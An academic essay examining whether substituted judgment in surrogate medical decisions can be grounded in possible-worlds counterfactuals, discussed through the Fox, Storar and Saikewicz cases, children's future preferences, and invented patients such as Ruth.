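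A defender could reply that the test excludes such hopes, because it requires Fox to perceive that his condition is irreversible. But then he must be certain of a prognosis that his own awakening seems to contradict. Even if he is, he will hardly want the doctors to remove the respirator during the conversation. He will tell them to wait until he is unconscious again. He could have given that instruction about a later condition a year before the operation, so there is no need to imagine him miraculously awake.

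Barnbaum also objects that the interval hides the problem instead of solving it. An example is the claim that if Richard Nixon could consent, he would consent to our cremating him. Nixon may have wanted cremation, but in any world where he can consent, he is alive and does not want to be burned. Imagining him alive for a while and then dead does not clarify what the claim was supposed to mean.

### Judging one world from another

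Barnbaum's own solution separates the world in which the patient decides from the world that the decision is about. She draws an analogy with the sentence "If I were six feet tall, I would be taller than I am". The sentence makes sense because "than I am" refers to the speaker's actual height, not her height in the imagined world, where she can't be taller than herself. Barnbaum is five feet five, so her six-foot counterpart is seven inches taller than she actually is.

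She tried several ways of applying this to consent. One was to imagine an ideal surrogate with all the patient's values, standing at his bedside. But if the surrogate says "in his position, I would want to die", we have to ask what the surrogate would want in a coma, which is the same puzzle we had about the patient.

Another approach was to put one counterfactual inside another: if the patient were able to consent, he would consent to dying if he were in a coma. But we evaluate the second "if" from the world where he is competent, and in the nearest world to that one where he is in a coma, the coma may not be like his actual one. Suppose that in the nearest world where Fox is competent, his operation went well. The nearest world to that one in which he is unconscious might be one where he is slow to wake from the anaesthetic, and he would certainly want the respirator then.

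Barnbaum then considered a version in which the patient consents to dying in every possible world where he is in a coma. That includes the actual world, but also worlds where his death would destroy the planet, and even the Rational Man would not consent to dying in those. She accepted a version in which the patient consents to dying if he is ever in the medical condition he is actually in.

Barnbaum (1999), in *Interpreting Surrogate Consent using Counterfactuals*, made this into a revised principle for surrogates. She calls the nearest world where the patient can consent the *consent world*. As Nagasawa quotes the principle, a surrogate's consent to a treatment is valid only if the patient, in the consent world, consents to that treatment in the actual world. Nagasawa objects that this is only a necessary condition, so meeting it does not show that the surrogate's consent is valid. He also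 finds the surrogate's role in the principle unclear. On his own formula, a surrogate's consent to removing a respirator is valid if and only if:

- the surrogate is legally recognised as the patient's surrogate; and
- if the patient were able to offer consent, the patient would consent to the removal of the respirator in the actual world.

To apply the second condition to Fox, a surrogate would go through these steps:

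1. Start with the actual Fox, who is deeply unconscious and has no hope of recovery.
2. Go to the nearest world where Fox can consent. He may be perfectly healthy there.
3. Describe the actual Fox's condition to him, and ask whether the doctors should remove the respirator in the actual world.
4. If he agrees, the condition is met.

Fox's remarks about Quinlan are good evidence for his answer, because he made them while conscious, about someone deeply unconscious. His principle is no longer an obstacle either, since the actual Fox satisfies it. The Rational Man can also give the expected answer, because he uses his reason in one world to judge its loss in another.

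The formula still doesn't specify how much the competent person knows about the actual world. The New Jersey court expected Quinlan to live for only a few more months, even on a respirator, but after her doctors disconnected it she breathed on her own and lived for nearly ten years. If her competent counterpart knew everything about the actual world, including its future, she would know that removing the respirator would lead to years in the same state. If she knew only what the doctors knew in 1976, she would expect to die soon and might choose differently. Barnbaum's phrase about the patient's actual medical condition fits the narrower view better, and no surrogate at the time could have used the wider one.

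Wrigley (2011), in *The Problem of Counterfactuals in Substituted Judgement Decision‐Making*, agrees that earlier writers interpreted the counterfactual badly, but argues that even a better interpretation often leaves it without a determinate truth value. He adds that we are under strong pressure to interpret many counterfactuals charitably, as true. That pressure is especially dangerous here because the same counterfactual could be about a healthy patient, a briefly lucid one, or a competent one judging the actual world. A sympathetic judge could pick whichever reading made the surrogate's claim true, so requiring the claim to be true would not constrain the surrogate.

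### Whether this is still a choice

A competent patient who consents to an operation permits a surgeon to do what would otherwise be an assault. Fox's competent counterpart cannot permit anything in the actual world, because he is not there to consent. Nagasawa raises a version of this worry in a footnote. He disapproves of a possible world in which an evil dictator rules the entire universe, but admits that his disapproval may not mean much.

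Barnbaum follows David Lewis in holding that each person exists in only one world, so the man who consents in the consent world is, strictly speaking, someone else who closely resembles Fox. This is odd, but Lewis's view implies the same for every counterfactual about Fox, even the claim that he would have been late if he had missed a bus, so it is not a special objection to the repair.

To deal with his own worry, Nagasawa offers an alternative to his second condition. If the patient were competent, she would *believe* that removing the respirator would be the best option for her if she were incompetent in her actual conditions. This requires her only to form an opinion about a hypothetical case, much as an ideal adviser does in some theories of a person's good, rather than to consent to anything in another world.

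But believing that something is best for oneself is different from choosing it. Suppose a woman believes it would be best for her if her doctors stopped treatment at once, but she would choose another week on the ventilator so her son could get home from abroad. On Nagasawa's main formula, her surrogate should not consent to stopping yet, while on the alternative, her surrogate may consent now. Anyone who supports substituted judgment for the sake of self-determination should prefer the main formula, since competent patients are free to put other people first. The alternative is closer to a best interests standard on which the patient decides what her interests are.

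Barnbaum's earlier wording keeps the choice without requiring anyone to consent across worlds. The competent Fox can decide, in his own world, that his doctors should remove the respirator if he himself is ever in a certain condition. The surrogate specifies that condition by describing the actual Fox. People make this kind of conditional decision when they sign a living will, as Barnbaum notes.

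This solution changes the standard, though, from the decision the patient would make now to a living will that she never wrote. The objections to living wills therefore apply to it too. One that Barnbaum mentions is that someone who is not yet gravely ill cannot give informed consent to what should happen when she is. This objection has little force in Fox's case, because a permanently unconscious man has no experiences for his healthy self to misjudge. It matters much more for a patient with dementia, whose competent self might be quite wrong about what her life would be like.

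### What the repair should hold fixed

In *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, Johansson and Broström accept that repairs within the possible-worlds framework may avoid the original problem, but object that the people who proposed these repairs did not sufficiently understand the moral basis of substituted judgment. They think a better understanding could greatly change what we assume about accuracy and objectivity in surrogates' decisions.

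Nagasawa's argument shows why the moral basis matters. He assumes from the start that Eichner's consent was valid, then looks for a formula that gives that result. Such a formula can match our judgment about Fox without explaining why a surrogate should defer to a competent counterpart at all.

The usual reason given for following a patient's hypothetical choice is that it respects her autonomy. Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, argue that the common reasons for letting people make their own decisions do not seem to apply to decisions nobody has made. For example, people often enjoy making their own choices, but a patient in a permanent vegetative state cannot enjoy anything. If an incompetent patient still has feelings, they will usually depend on whether others follow her present wishes, not the wishes she would have if competent.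 Parents also let children make choices so that they learn to run their own lives, but carrying out Fox's hypothetical choice would not help him regain that ability. Broström and Johansson do not claim to have decisively refuted the autonomy argument, but they think its defenders now have the burden of proof. The two-world repair does not meet that burden, because the patient's choice remains hypothetical.

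A defender could instead say that the point is to keep a person's care in line with the values she lived by. A surrogate with that aim would hold fixed the patient's values, loyalties and religious commitments, and imagine her able to judge her actual illness and prognosis. The surrogate would disregard any reasons for living that come only from being competent again, such as the pleasure of talking to her family or the hope of a second miracle. In Fox's case, this supports removing the respirator. It also lets the woman whose son is abroad have her extra week, because her love for him is one of the values she lived by.

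The same aim gives a much more disputable answer for some patients who are still conscious. Suppose the Rational Man develops dementia instead of falling into a coma. He can no longer reason, but he enjoys his meals and hums along to the radio, and he now needs antibiotics for pneumonia. His competent counterpart judges this life not worth living and refuses the drugs. His surrogate should refuse them too if her job is to uphold the values he lived by. But if her job is to look after the man he has become, his enjoyment counts, even though his former self would have dismissed it. Two surrogates could agree about his illness, his prognosis and the nearest world where he is competent, and still disagree about what they owe him, and a more careful formula would not settle that disagreement.

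## The nearest competent counterpart of someone who was never competent

Brother Fox's surrogate could draw on what Fox had said and valued over a long competent life. John Storar had never been competent, so his mother had no such evidence, although she visited him almost every day. Storar was 52 and had a mental age of about 18 months. He had lived in a state institution in Newark, New York, since he was five (Nagasawa mistakenly places the case in New Jersey). By 1980 he was dying of bladder cancer and losing so much blood that his doctors gave him regular transfusions. His mother wanted the transfusions stopped.

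### John Storar and Joseph Saikewicz

Doctors had found the cancer in 1979, and radiotherapy put it into remission. When the bleeding returned in March 1980, they concluded that the disease was incurable. Mrs Storar, a 77-year-old widow, first refused the transfusions, agreed to them the next day, and on 19 June asked the doctors to end them. The director of the institution asked a court for permission to continue the transfusions, and Mrs Storar applied for an order to stop them.

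The trial judge, Boehm, described a man who understood nothing of what was happening to him. Staff once had to tie down his arm so that he would not pull out the needle. He became very upset when he passed blood, apparently because he connected the blood going in with the blood coming out. Boehm ruled for Mrs Storar, finding "clear and convincing evidence" that stopping the transfusions would serve Storar's best interests and would also be his preference if he could make a decision and express it. Nagasawa quotes this finding without the part about best interests, so his criticism applies to only one of Boehm's two grounds.

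The evidence for Storar's hypothetical preference was thin. Mrs Storar testified that he would want the transfusions stopped because he obviously disliked them and tried to avoid them, but she could not tell whether he wanted to live. A toddler who fights off a vaccination also dislikes it, but nobody infers that she would refuse it if she understood its purpose. Sim and Wrigley (2026), in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, also question the usual assumption that a person would have consented to whatever he would have wanted. A competent man with Storar's cancer might badly want to be rid of the needle and still agree to every transfusion because he also wanted another month of life.

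New York's highest court reversed the ruling in March 1981. Wachtler (1981), in *Eichner v. Dillon*, wrote for the majority that it was "unrealistic" to try to determine what Storar would want if competent. He quoted an expert witness who had compared the question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" Because Storar was mentally an infant, the court applied the law on infants, which does not let a parent refuse life-saving treatment for a child, however good her intentions. The transfusions could not cure his cancer, but, like food, they could keep him from dying of something else first. The court concluded that the doctors should have been allowed to continue. They had continued, because the courts suspended Boehm's order during the appeals, and Storar died before the decision.

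Judge Jones, who dissented in *Eichner v. Dillon*, would have let Mrs Storar's decision stand. He pointed out that the trial court had never found how much longer the transfusions would keep Storar alive, or whether they would improve his life. A competent counterpart would have needed to know both to weigh the extra time against the distress.

Massachusetts had dealt with a similar case four years before Boehm's ruling. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had a mental age of under three, and had lived in institutions since 1923. In April 1976 doctors found that he had leukaemia. According to Liacos (1977), in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 per cent chance of remission, probably for between two and thirteen months. It would have made Saikewicz much sicker at first, and it required weeks of cooperation from a man who communicated by gestures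 and grunts. Without it, he would probably die within weeks or months and feel little pain. A probate judge ordered the doctors not to give him chemotherapy, the state's highest court upheld the order, and Saikewicz died that September without pain.

The Massachusetts court adopted substituted judgment as its standard and rejected a best interests test. Yet the probate judge's reasons against chemotherapy were the patient's age, his inability to cooperate, the side effects, the low chance of remission, the certainty of immediate suffering, and the quality of life he could expect afterwards. None of these is a fact about what Saikewicz valued. The judge did know that most competent patients accept chemotherapy, but he counted that in favour of treatment. Judge Meade, who decided the Fox case at trial, had reason to call the search for Saikewicz's own preferences "a ritualistic exercise, necessarily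 doomed to failure" (quoted in *The Preservation of Life and Self-Determination*).

In one respect, these two patients are easier to imagine as competent than Fox was. Nagasawa observes in a footnote that a formerly competent patient's critical condition is usually closely connected with his incompetence, whereas Storar's cancer was unrelated to his. A surrogate can therefore imagine Storar as competent without changing his cancer, but imagining Fox awake means changing the condition he is supposed to judge.

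But the treatment was bad for Storar largely because he did not understand it. A competent man can read a newspaper during a four-hour transfusion, and a competent Saikewicz could have cooperated with his chemotherapy. If the counterpart decides only for himself, he will ignore the fear and the restraints because he would not experience them. So the surrogate still needs to make the same correction as in the Fox case, and ask what the competent man thinks should happen to the actual patient.

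### Nagasawa's three reasons

Nagasawa gives three arguments that we cannot locate the nearest world where Storar can consent. We have no idea what that world is like, or even whether it differs from ours in its laws of nature or only in particular facts. We have no evidence of what Storar would decide there, because he never made a rational decision. And two worlds might be equally near, with Storar agreeing to end the transfusions in only one of them.

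Lewis's ranking of similarities helps us work out what the nearest world with a competent Storar would be like. There are two obvious ways to make him competent by the time of the hearing. One is to keep his first 52 years as they were and have him wake up competent that morning. That would violate the laws of nature on a large scale, because his brain would have to rewire itself overnight and he would have to gain a language and a working knowledge of the world from nowhere. The other is to change something early. The judgments do not give the cause of his disability, but suppose he was short of oxygen at birth. A slight shift in the position of the umbilical cord might then have let his brain develop normally under the ordinary laws. Lewis thought avoiding large violations of law mattered more than preserving history, so the world with the early change is nearer.

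This answers part of Nagasawa's question. The nearest competent Storar has lived an ordinary life under ordinary laws, and a doctor who discovered the cause of the disability could say roughly when that life began to differ from the actual one. This reason now rests mostly on ignorance about medical history.

However, the answer makes a surrogate's task harder. The nearest world where Fox is competent may match the actual world until shortly before his operation, so he and his counterpart share 83 years of history. Storar and his counterpart share no history after birth. The counterpart never lived at the institution where Storar's mother visited him. He might have become a Baptist, worked as a bookmaker, or died in Korea at 23.

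Nagasawa presents the lack of past decisions as another problem of evidence, and missing evidence does not show that there is no fact. But evidence can be missing for different reasons. The woman who told only a friend, who then died, that she would refuse a ventilator had still made a decision, whereas Storar never made one. Sim and Wrigley treat the two situations together when they write that substituted judgment cannot work as intended where a person's intentions "have not yet been formed, or cannot be known or learned", but the two need to be kept apart when the question is about truth rather than evidence.

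There may be a fact about what someone would have chosen even if they have never made a decision. A match that was never struck would still have lit if someone had struck it, because of its chemical make-up and the air around it. Storar's family and inborn temperament might similarly bear on what he would have chosen. If his family had been devout Jehovah's Witnesses for three generations, for example, it would be a fair guess that a competent son would have refused blood. But families and temperaments usually leave a great deal open, and nothing in the judgments suggests that Storar's were exceptions.

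Only the possibility of a tie bears directly on truth. Nagasawa says only that there might be a tie, but Lewis's ranking gives a reason to expect one. Two possible lives could begin with the same change at birth. In one, Storar nurses his father through a long illness and comes to dread being kept alive. In the other, he recovers from a pneumonia that his doctors thought hopeless, and afterwards accepts any treatment they offer. Both worlds match the actual one exactly until his birth, and neither does after that. One might still resemble the actual world more closely than the other, but Lewis gave approximate resemblance little or no weight. Small accidents over 52 years could shape a man's attitude to medicine in many ways, so it would be surprising if only one such life were nearest.

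A tie between nearest worlds doesn't matter to a surrogate if the counterpart chooses the same thing in all of them. Storar, if competent, would presumably have wanted a free and effective painkiller with no side effects, even though nobody can say which competent life he would have led. Nagasawa considers a similar reply, that any competent person would have stopped the transfusions, and answers that the controversy over the case shows otherwise. Saying that Storar would have chosen what the average person chooses requires assuming that he would have been average, and there is no evidence for that either.

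Nagasawa's argument is therefore strongest for decisions on which competent people disagree, which are also the ones most likely to end up in court.

### What the test allows when the worlds tie

Suppose two worlds tie for nearest, and the competent Storar would have the transfusions stopped in one and continued in the other. Under Nagasawa's formula, a surrogate's consent to stopping depends on whether the patient would consent to it. It seems fair to apply the same test to continuing. The results depend on the theory of conditionals and on whether Storar could have been competent at all.

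| | "If competent, he would have them stopped" | "If competent, he would have them continued" |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's rule, with a tie | false | false |
| Stalnaker's rule with supervaluation, with a tie | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| Either rule, if he could not possibly have been competent | vacuously true | vacuously true |

Under Lewis's rule, Mrs Storar's consent to stopping is invalid, and so is anyone's consent to continuing. But every week or two, when the next transfusion was due, the doctors had to either continue or stop. A judge might say that treatment must continue because she had failed to prove that her son would refuse it. That ruling would rely on a presumption in favour of treatment, which may be sensible but is not part of substituted judgment. Another judge could apply the same test to the same facts, but start from a presumption against putting needles into people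 without their consent, and order the doctors to stop.

New York's highest court explicitly took its presumption in favour of treatment from the law on infants. Such a presumption can be very harsh if applied without exceptions. McCormick and Veatch warned in *The Preservation of Life and Self-Determination* that if only a patient's own decision could justify withdrawing life support, no dying infant could ever be taken off it while it still worked. They thought guardians had to be able to judge what would benefit such patients.

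Stalnaker's rule is no more help to the judge. Under this rule, it is true that Storar would either have stopped the transfusions or continued them, but indeterminate which, and so indeterminate whether his mother's consent was valid. Edgington's approach would let the surrogate estimate a probability instead. Since Storar's life supplies no values to reason from, she would have to base her estimate largely on how other people choose.

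If Storar could not possibly have been competent, every decision passes the test, because both claims are vacuously true. His surrogate would have complete discretion, though nobody had argued that she should. This result holds only if Storar is competent in no possible world, however different its history, so a hopeless medical condition is not enough.

### Whether the competent man would still be John Storar

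The expert's remark about snow can be read as a point about this kind of impossibility. Nagasawa follows Wierenga in replying that a snowy summer involves no contradiction, and that the snow would not make it winter. The expert's question therefore has an answer, so it is a poor example of an unanswerable question. But the expert may have meant that anyone who could weigh up a blood transfusion would be too different from Storar to count as him.

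Whether that is right depends on what makes someone the same person in another possible world. Many philosophers hold that origin does, so anyone who grew from the same egg and sperm as Storar would be Storar, whatever happened to him later. On this view, he could easily have been competent if an accident at birth caused his disability. The answer is less clear if the cause was an extra chromosome already in the egg, because it is hard to say whether an egg without it would have been the same egg.

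Requiring some continuity of memory, character and values instead would exclude too much. The competent Storar would have none of the actual man's memories and hardly any of his habits, so he would count as somebody else, and both claims about his choice would be vacuously true. But a baby adopted at birth and raised in Brazil instead of Norway would also have different memories and values, and perhaps a different religion, and it seems obvious that this could have happened to the same child.

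On Lewis's view, the counterpart only has to resemble Storar closely enough, and which similarities matter can vary with the conversation. A geneticist may talk naturally about what a competent Storar would have been like, while a nurse who looked after him for twenty years may feel that no competent man could be him.

Settling the question of identity would still not show why the counterpart's choice should matter. Suppose Storar had an identical twin who escaped the accident at birth and grew up at home with their mother. The twin has the same genes and roughly the upbringing that a competent Storar would have had, so his opinion is about the best possible evidence of what a competent Storar would choose. If the twin said he would refuse the transfusions, most people would think he ought to be consulted as a brother, but not that Storar himself had in some sense refused. The counterpart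 may count as the same person as Storar, but his values are no closer to Storar's actual life than the twin's are, because they come from a life Storar never lived.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who defends substituted judgment as a way of keeping a person's care in line with the values he lived by. Given that aim, the surrogate in Fox's case knew to hold Fox's values fixed, but a surrogate for Storar would have to invent values for him and then defer to them.

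A defender could begin with what Storar cared about. He liked running about, stole cigarette butts and tried to eat them, and hated the needle. The defender could imagine a competent man who keeps these likes and dislikes and gains only the ability to understand his options. But a competent adult would have other concerns, such as work, friends, God or his mother's old age, and the surrogate would have to leave them all out so that they didn't outweigh the original ones. The imagined man would then be a clear-headed adviser whose only concern is how the actual man's days will go. He may be a good person to imagine, but he is working out Storar's best interests.

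Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion about young people who will never have capacity. They think a severe impairment is very likely to affect what a person values, so people without one are a doubtful guide to what that person would choose. Nobody could check the guess, since by definition no one in this group becomes an adult with capacity. They recommend deciding by the patient's best interests, giving some weight to his present wishes but no formal role to the preferences he would have had with capacity.

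### Claims that are too easy to accept

Wrigley objects to relying on counterfactuals because their truth often cannot be determined and because charity makes them too easy to accept. Both objections are strongest for patients like Storar. The tie between equally near competent counterparts supports the first, because it can leave the truth unsettled even when a surrogate knows everything about the patient.

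People ordinarily show this charity in conversation. Someone who hears that Caesar would have used catapults in Korea usually works out which facts about him the speaker is holding fixed and agrees on that understanding, rather than objecting that Caesar might have learned about artillery.

Such charity could help both Mrs Storar and the director of the institution. When she says that her son would want the transfusions stopped, a sympathetic listener imagines a man who hates needles and restraint as much as the actual Storar did. The director could reply that Storar had more energy after each transfusion and would want to keep his walks and his showers. The same listener then imagines a man who enjoys small pleasures and wants as many more weeks of them as he can get. Each claim seems right when the listener imagines the man who fits it. In Fox's case, someone who remembered what he had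 said could correct a listener who was too generous, but no memory of Storar counts against either picture.

Boehm was a careful judge who had heard seven medical experts, yet he found clear and convincing evidence of a preference that Storar had never been able to form. He probably found this easy to believe because he had already concluded that stopping treatment was best for Storar. In that case, a claim about what the patient would want adds nothing to the case for stopping, though it makes the decision look like the patient's own. Judges can resist the pressure to make such a claim, as New York's highest court did when it refused to speculate.

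### Children who will grow up

Nagasawa extends his argument to babies and small children, since they have never been competent either. But he overlooks an important difference, which is that most children will become competent. A surrogate who wonders what a competent version of a four-year-old would choose can try to predict what the child will be like at twenty, so she doesn't need to construct a competent version in another possible world.

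Wilkinson and colleagues explore what such predictions could be used for. They have in mind a preference predictor for children, a form of artificial intelligence that does not yet exist, but their main distinction applies equally to a parent's guess. They separate two questions about the future adult:

- *The counterfactual question:* what would the adult decide if she could come back from the future and make the decision now?
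- *The future-endorsement question:* which decision would the adult later be glad of, and which would she regret?

The main example is Hannah, a girl of 12 whose heart is failing because of the chemotherapy she had for leukaemia. She refuses a transplant, although her doctors think she will die within a few months without it. The case follows that of Hannah Jones, whose refusal made the British news in 2008. Jones later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad, because otherwise she would not be alive.

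Her remark answers the endorsement question. It is weaker evidence on the counterfactual one, because by then she knew that the operation had worked. If she went back to the age of 12 with that knowledge, of course she would accept, but with only an adult's judgment she would face the same risky operation after the same years of illness, and she might refuse again. The evidence is also one-sided, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out. If Hannah had died at 13, there would have been no adult to say whether refusing had been a mistake.

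The two questions become harder when the decision itself shapes the adult who will judge it. Suppose the parents of a deaf baby are considering a cochlear implant. If she has it, she grows up mainly among hearing people, and at twenty she is glad her parents agreed to it. If she does not, she grows up using sign language with deaf friends, and at twenty she is glad they refused. Wilkinson and colleagues call preferences like these *self-reinforcing*. Because she would approve of either decision, her approval gives the parents no reason to prefer one. Preferences can also be *self-negating*, in which case the person tends to regret whichever option was taken, and both options fail the test of later approval.

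Asking the counterfactual question instead does not help these parents. If a woman from each upbringing could come back from the future, the two would give opposite advice. Until the parents decide, nothing makes either of them the baby's real future self. This is much like the tie between Storar's competent lives, except that the parents will bring one of the two women into existence. She will probably tell them they chose well.

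Even a single, reliable prediction would lack the authority of an adult's earlier wishes. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that a competent adult has a stake in what happens to her later and hopes others will respect her wishes if she loses the ability to decide. That gives her a plausible right to govern her future care. A future adult has no similar right over the child she used to be, since that adult does not exist yet and may never exist. They argue that overruling the 12-year-old Hannah on the authority of an older Hannah would be incoherent if the older Hannah will exist only because someone overruled the younger one. It is also unclear which older Hannah's views should count, since her views at 18 may change by the time she is 40.

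They conclude that predicted preferences cannot support substituted judgment for children the way past preferences can for adults. The predictions can still be evidence about a child's best interests, because the adult she becomes may know better than anyone how she copes with adversity and what matters to her.

They also consider an argument for giving the predictions more weight. When a decision can wait, as with a tattoo, many countries make the child wait until she is 18 and then let her choose. If her parents could predict that choice accurately, they might seem to have no reason to wait. But waiting lets her make the decision herself, and she may surprise everyone, whereas acting on a prediction when she is 12 gets her at best the same tattoo. A heart transplant often cannot wait, so someone else may have to decide, and the parents' justification for agreeing to it is then that it will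 be good for her.

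## How competent, how informed and in what mood: the conditions the question leaves open

John Storar's surrogate had too little evidence of what he would want. Surrogates for people who were competent for fifty or sixty years can have too much, because people change. The same woman may have been bold at forty, cautious at seventy and badly frightened in the month before she fell ill, and she was competent at all three times. A surrogate who asks what she would choose if competent still has to decide whether to imagine her as she was at forty, at seventy or in that last month.

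In *What the patient would have decided*, Broström, Johansson and Nielsen argue that this gap is a basic fault in the substituted judgment standard. They take the standard literally, as being about what the patient would actually have done in different circumstances. Nobody can work that out without a description of those circumstances, and the usual formulation supplies only the word "competent". It leaves open how competent she is and all the other decision conditions, such as her beliefs and mood. Broström and Johansson argue that until these conditions are specified, it is unclear what the standard even means.

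### One patient and four answers

Ruth, an invented patient, is 76, and a stroke has left her awake but unable to follow a conversation. She recognises her sister and likes having the radio on. Now her kidneys are failing, and without dialysis she will die within weeks. Her doctors could offer it, but she would be attached to a machine for four hours, three times a week. She left no instructions, so her sister has to decide.

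Ruth was mildly depressed for most of her adult life and put off decisions until somebody else made them for her. The depression lifted only for a period in her forties, when she ran a primary school. When she developed cancer during that period, she insisted on every treatment the hospital could offer. In the months before her stroke she was depressed again and slept badly. She understood what dialysis was for, but a neighbour had convinced her that it was far more painful than doctors admit.

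Ruth's sister applies the repair from Brother Fox's case. She imagines a competent Ruth and asks her what the doctors should do for the actual Ruth. The answer depends on which competent version of Ruth the sister imagines.

| How the sister imagines Ruth | What Ruth decides |
|---|---|
| As she was when last competent | She refuses dialysis, because she expects it to be agony. |
| At the height of her powers | She accepts it for as long as it keeps her alive. |
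| As she characteristically chose | She puts off the decision and hopes that someone else will make it. |
| Under improved conditions: rested, no longer depressed, correctly informed and with time to think | She accepts a six-week trial, and wants the doctors to stop if the sessions distress her. |

According to *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making*, Broström, Johansson and Nielsen find a difficulty with each of the four ways of completing the question.

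The advantage of imagining the patient as she was when last competent is that this version of her is recent. But many people lose competence slowly, so just before they lose it, their judgment is already much worse than it used to be.

The preferences Ruth held at the height of her powers may be thirty years out of date. People often change their minds about life-sustaining treatment, and *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites research that those without an advance directive are more likely to do so. They are also the people most likely to need substituted judgment. Preferences also depend on outside circumstances. Ruth may have fought her cancer so hard partly because she had a school to run, and she retired long ago.

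Asking what a patient typically chose avoids having to pick one moment in her life, but a lifelong habit can be a bad one. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen give the example of a patient who was mildly depressed for most of his life and would have been too apathetic to decide. Knowing this doesn't help a surrogate, because the doctors must either start the treatment or not.

We can avoid these faults by imagining Ruth in better conditions than she was ever in, but then we are imagining a woman who never existed. The same is true of a fifth proposal, which combines conditions from different times in the patient's life so that the mixture is recent, favourable and characteristic enough. If the aim is to let Ruth go on running her own life, her sister needs a reason to treat what this composite woman would decide as Ruth's own decision.

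Ruth's history is designed to make the four answers differ, but for many real patients they would agree. A woman who refused blood transfusions throughout her adult life, in good moods and bad, would refuse one however her surrogate completes the question. So a surrogate can try several completions first, and choose between them only if the answers differ.

When they do differ, it can be hard to tell which differences matter. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* describes Phil, a retired philosopher who lived for rational inquiry and for his family. Late in life he developed anxiety and panic attacks, and then a stroke left him permanently unconscious on a respirator. The younger Phil would probably have had it removed, while the older Phil would probably have found that decision too daunting. The article favours the younger Phil's choice because it treats the anxiety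 as a disturbance of his judgment. But it accepts that if he had come to value security above everything else, his daughter, who must decide for him, should follow the older Phil. She therefore has to judge whether anxiety disturbed his judgment or his values had changed, and she might not be able to tell even from a fuller description of his panic attacks.

### Keeping everything else as it was

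The possible-world theories seem to mean that Ruth's sister does not need to choose how to fill in the conditions the question leaves open. The nearest world where Ruth is competent differs from the actual one only as much as her competence requires, so everything else about her stays the same.

Asking what a patient would say in the nearest possible world where they are competent works well for some patients. Suppose a car knocks a healthy man of fifty off his bicycle, and he needs an operation while he is unconscious. In the nearest world where he is competent, he has the same beliefs and values as before the accident, and he is in an ordinary mood that nobody would want to correct. His wife can ask what he would say about the operation in that state.

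Ruth's stroke was sudden too, so the rule also picks out a definite version of her, but it is the sleepless, depressed woman who believed her neighbour. If the rule changes only what her competence requires, it keeps her mistakes as well as her values. It would also keep any time pressure, so if her doctors had needed an answer within ten minutes, the nearest competent Ruth would have only ten minutes to think.

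Broström and Johansson (2009), in *A Virtue-Ethical Approach*, imagine a patient who is only just competent, has a migraine, is thinking sloppily, and is listening to a persuasive friend she depends on too much. They believe that nobody, whatever their moral theory, would want a surrogate to follow the decision she makes in that state.

The rule is harder to apply when a patient declines gradually, as in dementia. Two ways of measuring nearness pick out different competent versions of her, and neither is the patient as she was when last competent. If nearness means overall resemblance, the nearest version may have recovered just enough to pass the threshold for competence, which makes her the least competent adviser available. Lewis's ranking rules out an overnight repair of the brain, as it did in Storar's case, so the nearest version may be one in whom the disease failed to take hold years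 earlier. She would then have had several years of healthy life that the actual patient never had, and may have changed her mind about many things.

A defender of the rule could say that worlds where Ruth is calm and well informed count as nearer, since Stalnaker and Lewis both let context determine which similarities matter. But Ruth's sister would then have to decide that the depression and the neighbour's stories should not count before she could say which world was nearest. Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, made this point about similarity in general. The similarities we count have to reflect the considerations we would have used to judge the counterfactual anyway, so appealing to the nearest world cannot replace those considerations.

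### Choosing a completion by its purpose

Broström, Johansson and Nielsen think the choice of conditions has to come from the moral purpose of substituted judgment. A defender of the standard must either argue for one set of conditions or explain why none is needed, and Broström expects the answer to depend on why the patient's hypothetical decision matters.

Suppose that what Ruth would want if competent matters because it extends her self-determination. Competent patients are free to decide while depressed, in a hurry or under a neighbour's influence, and doctors must respect their refusals. Ruth's sister could therefore argue that the imagined choice should include Ruth's fear of dialysis, since the fear was her own. But if Ruth had actually refused out of fear, a good doctor would have explained what dialysis is like and given her time to reconsider. A surrogate who imagines only the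 refusal leaves out the conversation that would normally follow it.

Broström doubts that defenders of this justification can solve the problem. If they say that the details hardly matter, it is difficult to see how the standard protects any particular value connected with self-determination. If they specify the details, they must show that their choice fits both the idea of autonomy and our firmest judgments about cases, which he thinks they are unlikely to manage. He acknowledges that this is not a proof, and someone may yet find a way to specify the details that fits both.

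The choice is easier if the purpose is to keep Ruth's care in line with her own values. Her sister can then correct the false belief about pain, since Ruth did not value being wrong about dialysis. Her sister could also separate Ruth's values from her powers of judgment, and combine the values Ruth held at 76 with the clearest judgment Ruth was capable of. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* points out that a patient's most recent state is often a bad one for making decisions, but that this is no reason to distrust her most recent values. Broström also favours somewhat improved conditions, in which the patient knows the relevant facts, has thought the matter through and is free from undue influence.

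Even people who want to predict patients' choices by computer have to decide which choice to predict. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends a proposed model that would estimate an individual patient's preferences. The model is meant to identify treatments that fit her deeper preferences and values, rather than those she would in fact choose, since irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing mood might drive that choice.

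But values and moods are not always easy to separate. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* observes that people need emotions to recognise what they should do and to resolve to do it. If the sister imagined Ruth without any feelings about dying or leaving her family, Ruth might not reach a decision at all. The sister needs to imagine her without the panic but with her affection intact. Lifelong depression is a harder case because it may be why Ruth came to prize quiet and dread being a nuisance. If she had never been depressed, she might not have those values.

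In *A Virtue-Ethical Approach*, Broström and Johansson propose a different purpose for substituted judgment, which is to show respect for the patient as a person with her own point of view. It would be disrespectful to decide as Ruth would have decided with a migraine and a domineering friend. They think it would be just as disrespectful to imagine her massively educated about everything from logic to what is worth caring about, because that would replace her point of view with the surrogate's supposedly more enlightened one. Between these extremes, they don't require the surrogate to imagine any particular version of the patient. Either the patient as she was when last competent or the patient at the height of her powers might do. Egonsson (2010) adds that, if substituted judgment is justified in this way, the relative importance of a patient's consent and her preferences depends on whether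 one stresses respect or care.

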